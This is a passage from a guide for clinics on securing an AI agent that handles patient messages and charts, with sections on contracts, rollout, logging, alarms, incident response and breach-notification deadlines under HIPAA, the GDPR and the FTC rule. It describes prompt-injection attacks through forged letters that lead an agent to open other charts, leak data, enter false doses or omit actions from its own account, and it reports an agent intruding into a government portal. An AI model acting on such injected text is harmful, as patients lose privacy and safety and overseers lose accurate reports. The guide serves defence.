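A standard business associate agreement obliges the supplier to report security incidents, and HIPAA's definition of an incident includes attempts as well as successes. Many agreements deal with the flood of trivial attempts, such as automated scans of a server, by treating one general sentence as sufficient notice of them all. A supplier could argue that this sentence also covers injections that its filters blocked. The clinic should therefore mention prompt injection by name and add terms like these:

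- The supplier tests the exact version in use against attackers who adapt, and shares the results before each change of model, filter or tool.
- The clinic may run its own injection tests with synthetic patients.
- The supplier reports a successful injection within 24 hours, even if it happened at another customer using the same product.
- The clinic gets the logs it needs to see what the agent read, opened, changed and sent.
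- The clinic may suspend the agent without penalty after an incident or an unexplained change.

The 24-hour limit is a suggested contract term. HHS has proposed the same limit for a different event, a business associate activating its contingency plan. News from other customers matters because attackers can reuse a letter that works against others. Many terms of service restrict security testing, so permission to test is also important.

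The AEPD advises controllers to review the terms of online services throughout the life of the system, because providers often change them unilaterally and sometimes change the service itself without notice. It also suggests that shared components such as the language model keep no content from prompts, while each organisation keeps its own log. This avoids leaving a second copy of patients' charts with the model's host, but it only works if the clinic's own log is complete.

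A small practice may be unable to negotiate these terms. It can buy through a larger group that can, or choose a supplier that already offers them. If neither is possible, it can still decide not to give the agent access to clinical notes.

### Introducing the agent in stages

In *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose dividing pre-launch checks among several groups. Developers document where the training data and model came from, the hospital's IT security team verifies this and checks for tampering, and a clinical governance committee oversees tests of medical performance. If a model fails, staff escalate the case instead of just rejecting the model, because a late failure may be a sign of deliberate tampering. The article is a viewpoint, and they haven't tested the scheme in a hospital. Still, the division of work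 is sensible, because clinicians can't inspect a model for hidden changes and security staff can't judge whether advice on a blood thinner is sound.

Goh and colleagues also recommend starting with clearly bounded functions. The AEPD similarly suggests starting with lower-risk work, and mentions an observation mode in which an agent watches how people work before it adapts its own responses. For the inbox agent, a clinic could use these stages:

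1. The agent answers synthetic messages, including hostile ones, in a copy of the system with no real patients.
2. It handles appointment requests without access to clinical notes.
3. It drafts answers to medication questions for a small group of patients whose records staff have checked, and a nurse approves each one.
4. The clinic adds more patients or tasks one at a time, after the owner has reviewed the results.

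The clinic should decide beforehand what will stop the rollout. A single reply containing another patient's data should be enough to stop it. If nurses start correcting more drafts, that might justify only a pause.

If nobody attacks the agent during its first three months, the clinic learns how well it handles honest messages but almost nothing about how it handles hostile ones. Staff therefore need to keep testing the agent with synthetic attacks at every stage, including after launch. The clinic should also check how well human review works. The AEPD recommends regular audits of human supervision, which could include the deliberate errors described earlier.

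### Training staff

Training should concentrate on problems staff can notice, such as a draft that mentions the wrong patient, a recommendation that doesn't match the chart, or a new address that nobody has confirmed. It should also teach them whom to call and how to stop the agent. Staff can't learn to spot every injection, because some of the text is invisible to people and some reads like an ordinary clinical note.

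Staff need different training depending on their jobs. Receptionists who file faxes need to know that a forged letter filed under a real patient's name can mislead the agent months later. Clinicians need practice in disagreeing with the agent's drafts, even when they read well. Managers need to understand why connecting another tool to the agent may require a new risk assessment. Everyone needs to know that personal chatbot accounts are not approved for patient charts, and which approved tool to use instead.

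Staff learn more from a short drill than from another set of slides. The owner can announce that the agent has sent a suspicious reply and see whether staff switch it off, keep the evidence and continue answering messages by hand. If the only person who knows how to disable the agent is on holiday, the clinic finds out before a real incident.

### Evidence for an auditor

HHS says its investigations suggest that many organisations don't document their security measures or how they implemented them. The current rule requires them to keep the required documents for six years from creation or from the date they were last in effect, whichever is later. For an agent, good evidence shows the control operating:

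| Rule | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA access control | The agent has its own account and can open one patient's chart per task | A dated test in which the system refused a second chart |
| HIPAA authentication | Patients log in before the agent discusses their records | A test request from an unverified address, and the refusal |
| HIPAA integrity | A clinician approves any change to medication | A sample of changes, with the source document and approver for each |
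| HIPAA transmission security | Software encrypts messages and fixes the recipient | The current settings and a blocked message to an unapproved address |
| HIPAA training | Staff practise stopping the agent | Attendance records, drill results and what changed afterwards |
| HIPAA supplier contracts | The contract covers injection tests and incident notice | The signed terms and test results for the version in use |
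| GDPR Article 32 | Staff repeat a fixed set of tests after each update | Dated results, including failures and repairs |
| DCB0160 | The clinical safety officer reviews hazards from false text | A hazard log and safety case that match the current agent |

An auditor can learn a lot by choosing one agent from the inventory and asking its owner to demonstrate these controls on synthetic records. A policy and a supplier's certificate alone don't establish whether the agent can open the wrong chart. A file that contains only successful tests also deserves questions, because the tests are probably too easy.

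## Detecting an attack and reporting a breach

An agent that follows injected instructions usually looks like it is doing its normal job. It uses its valid credential, searches charts with the tool the clinic gave it, and sends messages through the usual mail service. Security software that looks for failed logins, unknown devices or malicious programs may find nothing wrong. The agent's account of its work isn't reliable either, because injected text can make it leave things out, as happened in EchoLeak.

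A clinic can catch many attacks by comparing what the agent did with what its task required. An inbox agent normally opens charts, but it has no reason to open a second patient's chart when answering one patient's question about ibuprofen. To make this comparison, the clinic needs a log that links each action to a task and to the text the agent had already read.

### What to log

The HIPAA Security Rule requires mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems containing electronic PHI. A typical record system logs which account opened which chart, and when. This could reveal that the agent opened 40 charts on Tuesday night, but not that a faxed letter prompted it. For each task, the agent's log should therefore also include:

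- everything the agent read, with its source, version and time of arrival;
- every tool call and its exact parameters, including calls that software blocked;
- every chart the agent opened, and which types of data it retrieved;
- every message sent, web address contacted, and change to a chart or to the agent's memory;
- the model version, the standing instructions, and the name of anyone who approved an action.

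The software around the model should write this log, because a misled model could record something false. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit or delete it.

A log that copies everything the agent reads soon contains parts of thousands of charts, without the restrictions that protect the originals. An entry that a practice has hidden from a patient's online record could appear in the log in plain text. If someone steals the log, the clinic has a second breach to report. The AEPD lists both traceability and strict retention periods among its measures for agents, and a clinic has to balance the two.

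A clinic can log just a document's number, version and hash when the record system keeps the original. It then needs full copies only of things that could change or disappear, such as web pages and outgoing messages. It might delete those copies after 90 days but keep the list of actions for more than a year, since a letter filed in March can mislead the agent in November. These periods are suggestions, not legal limits.

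Only a few people should have access to the log. If the clinic uses a model to review it, that model should have no tools, because the log contains the attacker's text, which could mislead that model too.

### Which patterns should raise an alarm

| Pattern | Possible attack | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to open a chart unrelated to its task | Theft of another patient's data | Two patients with the same name |
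| Software blocks a call to a forbidden tool or address | An injection that has already misled the model | A faulty update |
| A recipient's address first appears in a document the agent has just read | A forged request for records | A specialist who has moved |
| An outgoing web address contains a long, unreadable string | Data hidden in the address | An ordinary tracking link |
| Several incoming documents share an odd passage | Repeated attempts by one attacker | A hospital's standard template |
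| The agent enters a dose that conflicts with the confirmed list | A false entry | A genuine change of treatment |

When the software blocks a tool call, someone should check the rest of that task, even though the control worked. The model may already have been following an attacker's instructions, as in some of Kearns's trials, and the letter containing those instructions may also have made the agent do something that the software allowed.

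A clinic can also add a fictitious patient to the record system, with no appointments or messages. Nobody has a reason to open that chart, so any attempt by the agent to open it is a strong warning. To catch slow leaks, the clinic can total the data sent to each recipient over several weeks.

Some alarms should trigger an automatic shutdown of the agent, which the AEPD calls a circuit breaker. However, an attacker who learns what triggers it could shut down the inbox by sending a few letters. A safer design suspends the task and quarantines the document after a single alarm, and stops the whole agent after repeated alarms or an attempt to open the synthetic chart.

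None of these alarms will catch bad advice that the agent bases on the right chart and sends to the right patient. A clinician or the patient has to notice it, so each reply should include a phone number for reporting anything odd.

### What to do first

Once someone suspects an attack, the clinic should respond in this order:

1. **Stop the agent.** Its owner cuts off its tools and sends incoming messages to staff. Deleting or reinstalling the agent at this point could destroy evidence.
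2. **Revoke its credentials.** A stopped agent's tokens may still work, and an attacker may have copies. The clinic also disconnects linked accounts and replaces the credential of any program that issues tokens to the agent.
3. **Preserve evidence.** Staff copy the logs, the agent's memory, its settings and the suspicious document. They keep the document in its original format, because a printout loses invisible text. The clinic asks the supplier in writing to suspend any automatic deletion of logs.
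4. **Clear poisoned memory.** After copying the memory, the clinic empties it or restores a version from before the hostile document arrived. It also blocks the agent from reading the document again, since a copy left in the chart could cause the same problem.
5. **Check charts for false entries.** Staff review everything the agent has written since the document arrived, not just since the alarm. They correct the copies in notes and summaries, and warn any pharmacy or hospital that received them.
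6. **Establish whose data leaked.** The clinic compares the charts the agent opened with everything it sent. If the log has gaps, the clinic may have to assume that every chart within the agent's reach leaked.

If the agent could change medication, a clinician should start checking doses immediately, because a patient may be due to take the wrong dose that evening. Others should deal with the credentials and evidence at the same time.

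Before restarting the agent, the clinic should close the path the attack used and test the fix with synthetic records. It should also tell the supplier right away, because the supplier's other customers may have received the same letter.

### When HIPAA requires notice

HIPAA presumes that any use or disclosure of PHI that the Privacy Rule doesn't permit is a breach. According to HHS's *Breach Notification*, an organisation can rebut this presumption by showing a low probability that someone has compromised the information. Its assessment must cover at least four factors:

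| Factor | Applied to the clinic's agent |
|---|---|
| The type and amount of information, and how easily it identifies people | Names with diagnoses are worse than a list of appointment times |
| Who received or used it | An unknown attacker is worse than a hospital that is itself bound by HIPAA |
| Whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it | Logs may show that a message bounced, or that software blocked it |
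| How far the organisation has reduced the risk | Another clinic's written confirmation that it deleted a chart helps, but an attacker's promise doesn't |

The organisation has to prove its case, so missing logs count against it. It may also skip the assessment and notify everyone. This is often sensible after a clear leak, because the time is better spent helping patients.

The duty applies only to "unsecured" PHI, which excludes properly encrypted data, but this rarely spares a clinic after an injection.

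A clinic must notify patients without unreasonable delay and no later than 60 days after discovering the breach. The notice goes by first-class mail, or by email if the patient has agreed. It describes what happened, the types of information involved, how patients can protect themselves and what the clinic is doing about the breach. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the clinic must also tell HHS by the same deadline. For a smaller breach, it has until 60 days after the end of the calendar year to tell HHS. If more than 500 residents of one state are affected, the clinic must also tell prominent news media there.

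The 60 days begin when anyone on the clinic's staff knows of the breach, or would have known with reasonable diligence. *HIPAA Breach Notification*, a guide by the compliance company D3Rx, gives the example of a front-desk employee who notices a misdirected fax on Friday and reports it on Monday. The clinic's 60 days begin on Friday. If an alarm sits unread for two weeks, the 60 days could likewise begin before anyone reads it.

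A supplier that is a business associate has up to 60 days to tell the clinic. The clinic's 60 days normally start when it hears from the supplier, so patients could wait 120 days. If the supplier is legally the clinic's agent, meaning the clinic controls how it does the work, the clinic's 60 days start when the supplier discovers the breach. A contract that requires notice within 24 hours avoids most of the added delay.

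The 60-day limit is a maximum, and some state laws set shorter limits. California, for example, gives many licensed clinics 15 business days. Presence Health, an Illinois hospital network, paid HHS $475,000 in 2017 after taking more than three months to report a breach that affected 836 people.

### The 72-hour report under the GDPR

Article 33 of the GDPR requires a controller to report a personal data breach to the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The only exception is a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Weekends count towards the 72 hours, and a controller that reports late must explain the delay.

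European regulators consider a controller aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The controller may investigate briefly first, but it can't wait for a full explanation. The first report can give an approximate number of patients and leave the details for later. The GDPR requires a processor to tell the controller without undue delay but sets no limit in hours.

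Under Article 34, the controller must also tell the people affected without undue delay if the breach is likely to create a high risk for them. A breach that exposes medical records to a stranger will almost always meet this test. The controller must document every breach, including those it doesn't have to report.

The EU may loosen these rules through the digital omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes a longer deadline of 96 hours and a common reporting template. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus Package* explains that controllers would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk.

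The EU's member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. It also proposes a 96-hour deadline for reporting breaches, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the states want national reporting portals instead of the Commission's single EU portal. Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament settles its own position, which should happen in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

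The 72-hour rule therefore still applies in December 2026. Under the proposal, a clinic would still have to report a leak of full charts, because the risk to patients is high, but it might no longer have to report less serious incidents. The omnibus would not change UK law, which has its own 72-hour rule.

The European Data Protection Board has drafted a common form for these reports, the *Template for personal data breach notification* (2026). Its consultation on the draft closed in August, and the board has not yet decided when regulators will start using it. Clinics can already use the draft to plan which facts they would need to collect.

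### Consumer health apps

If a patient connects her records to a consumer assistant that HIPAA doesn't cover, the FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024) may apply. It covers companies that offer personal health records, including apps with the technical capacity to draw health information from several sources. An assistant that links to hospital portals fits this description better than a general chatbot does.

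The rule treats unauthorised disclosures, as well as thefts, as breaches. The FTC (2024) cites its settlements with GoodRx and Easy Healthcare, which had shared users' health data with advertising platforms and failed to report the disclosures. A leak caused by a prompt injection in a web page would also count, because the user never authorised the attacker to have the data.

The company must tell affected users without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. If 500 or more people are affected, it must tell the FTC at the same time. Some web pages still give the ten-business-day FTC deadline from the 2009 version of the rule. For a smaller breach, the company must report to the FTC within 60 days after the end of the year. It must also tell the media if a breach affects 500 or more residents of a state.

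In most cases, the notice must identify any third party that acquired the data. After an injection, the company may know only the web address that received the data, so it should give users that address.

### Records the agent opened but didn't send

Suppose a letter containing injected instructions makes the agent open 40 charts, but software blocks every attempt to send anything out. Under HIPAA, the agent has still used PHI for a purpose the Privacy Rule doesn't permit, so the incident is presumed to be a breach.

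HIPAA makes an exception for unintentional access by staff, or others acting under the clinic's authority, if they act in good faith and within the scope of that authority. This exception probably does not cover software following an outsider's instructions. The clinic has a better argument under the four-factor assessment. If complete logs show that no unauthorised person received or viewed the data, the clinic can reasonably conclude that the probability of compromise is low. It should then keep the assessment and not notify anyone outside the clinic. Without such logs, it should notify the patients.

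In its 2016 guidance on ransomware (software that locks an organisation's data until it pays a ransom), HHS considers the locked data "acquired" because an outsider has taken control of it, even if no copy has left the organisation. An investigator could extend this reasoning to an attacker who controls an agent. The comparison is fairly weak if the attacker has only sent a letter and received nothing back, but stronger if the attacker could keep directing the agent.

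Before concluding that no data has leaked, the clinic has to check search terms, images on staff screens, shared folders and the agent's memory. Data in the memory could still appear in a later reply to someone else.

Under the GDPR, unauthorised access alone counts as a personal data breach. The clinic must document the breach, but needn't report it to the regulator if the logs show that a risk to patients is unlikely. Under the FTC's rule, unauthorised access counts as acquisition of the data unless the company has reliable evidence that the data wasn't acquired. Under all three laws, the outcome depends largely on the quality of the logs.

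### False entries without a leak

European law and HIPAA differ most when an injection changes a record but discloses nothing. The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach expressly includes unlawful alteration. If a forged letter makes the agent double the blood thinner dose in a patient's record, the clinic has a breach, and it probably has to tell both the regulator and the patient because her health is at risk.

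HIPAA's definition of a breach covers the "acquisition, access, use, or disclosure" of PHI but doesn't mention alteration (Bricker Graydon, *HIPAA Regulations*). If the agent opened the right patient's chart for a legitimate task and then wrote a false dose, the clinic could argue that no reportable breach occurred. However, the ransomware guidance suggests that a high risk to data integrity may indicate compromise. HHS hasn't settled the question for AI agents.

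The change is still a security incident under HIPAA, because the definition includes unauthorised modification. The clinic must respond to it and document the outcome. Whatever the breach rule requires, staff should call the patient the same day, since she needs to know which dose to take. In England, a legal duty of candour also requires health care providers to tell patients about certain safety incidents that cause harm. If the agent counts as a medical device, its maker also needs to know.

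### A leak affecting 1,200 patients

Suppose a clinic uses the original, unsupervised inbox agent, with access to every chart. A forged referral letter arrives on Monday 28 September 2026. On Wednesday the agent sends details from 1,200 charts to an outside address. At 5 pm on Thursday 1 October, a nurse notices one of these messages in the sent folder, but she doesn't mention it until Friday morning. The agent's owner then stops it and revokes its credentials. By 4 pm on Friday, the clinic has confirmed the leak from the logs.

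The table shows the deadlines for a US clinic and for an EU or UK clinic. The last column shows the deadlines for a US consumer assistant that leaks 1,200 users' records on the same dates.

| Date | US clinic (HIPAA) | EU or UK clinic (GDPR or UK GDPR) | US consumer assistant (FTC rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 1 October, 5 pm | The 60 days begin | The clinic has a suspicion to investigate | The 60 days begin |
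| Friday 2 October, 4 pm | Staff start listing the patients | The 72 hours begin | Staff start listing the users |
| Monday 5 October, 4 pm | No deadline | Latest time to tell the regulator | No deadline |
| As soon as the list is ready | Tell patients without unreasonable delay | Tell patients without undue delay | Tell users without unreasonable delay |
| Monday 30 November | Latest date to tell all 1,200 patients, HHS and, if more than 500 live in one state, the media there | No fixed date, but patients should have heard weeks earlier | Latest date to tell all 1,200 users, the FTC and, if 500 or more live in one state, the media there |

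The European clinic would be safer counting the 72 hours from Thursday evening, because a regulator might decide that the nurse's discovery had already made the clinic certain enough of a breach. Its report would be due at 5 pm on Sunday. Under the 96-hour proposal, counting from Friday afternoon, it would have until 4 pm on Tuesday 6 October.

The thresholds for telling the media differ slightly. If 700 of the patients live in one state and 500 in another, the US clinic must tell the media only in the first state, while the consumer company must do so in both. If the leak had affected only 400 patients, the clinic would still have to tell them by 30 November but could wait until 1 March 2027 to tell HHS.

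If the supplier had found the leak on 1 October and waited the full 60 days to tell the clinic, the patients might not have heard until 29 January 2027. Even a warning sent quickly may not reach the right person. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI emailed a generic public mailbox on 10 September to tell the Australian government about its agent's June intrusion. The clinic should give its supplier a phone number and a mailbox that someone checks every day.

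Some of the US clinic's 1,200 letters will probably have out-of-date addresses. If that is true for ten or more patients, the clinic must post a notice either on its home page for at least 90 days or in major local media, and the notice must include a toll-free number. The European clinic may have to contact more than 1,200 people, because the GDPR also protects relatives and neighbours whom the charts describe.

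Some of these letters could put patients in danger. If Ella's husband opens one that mentions notes about domestic abuse, he learns what she told her GP. Before sending anything, staff should check the affected charts for safeguarding flags and find a safe way to reach those patients. Any letter that someone else might open should describe the leaked information only in general terms.
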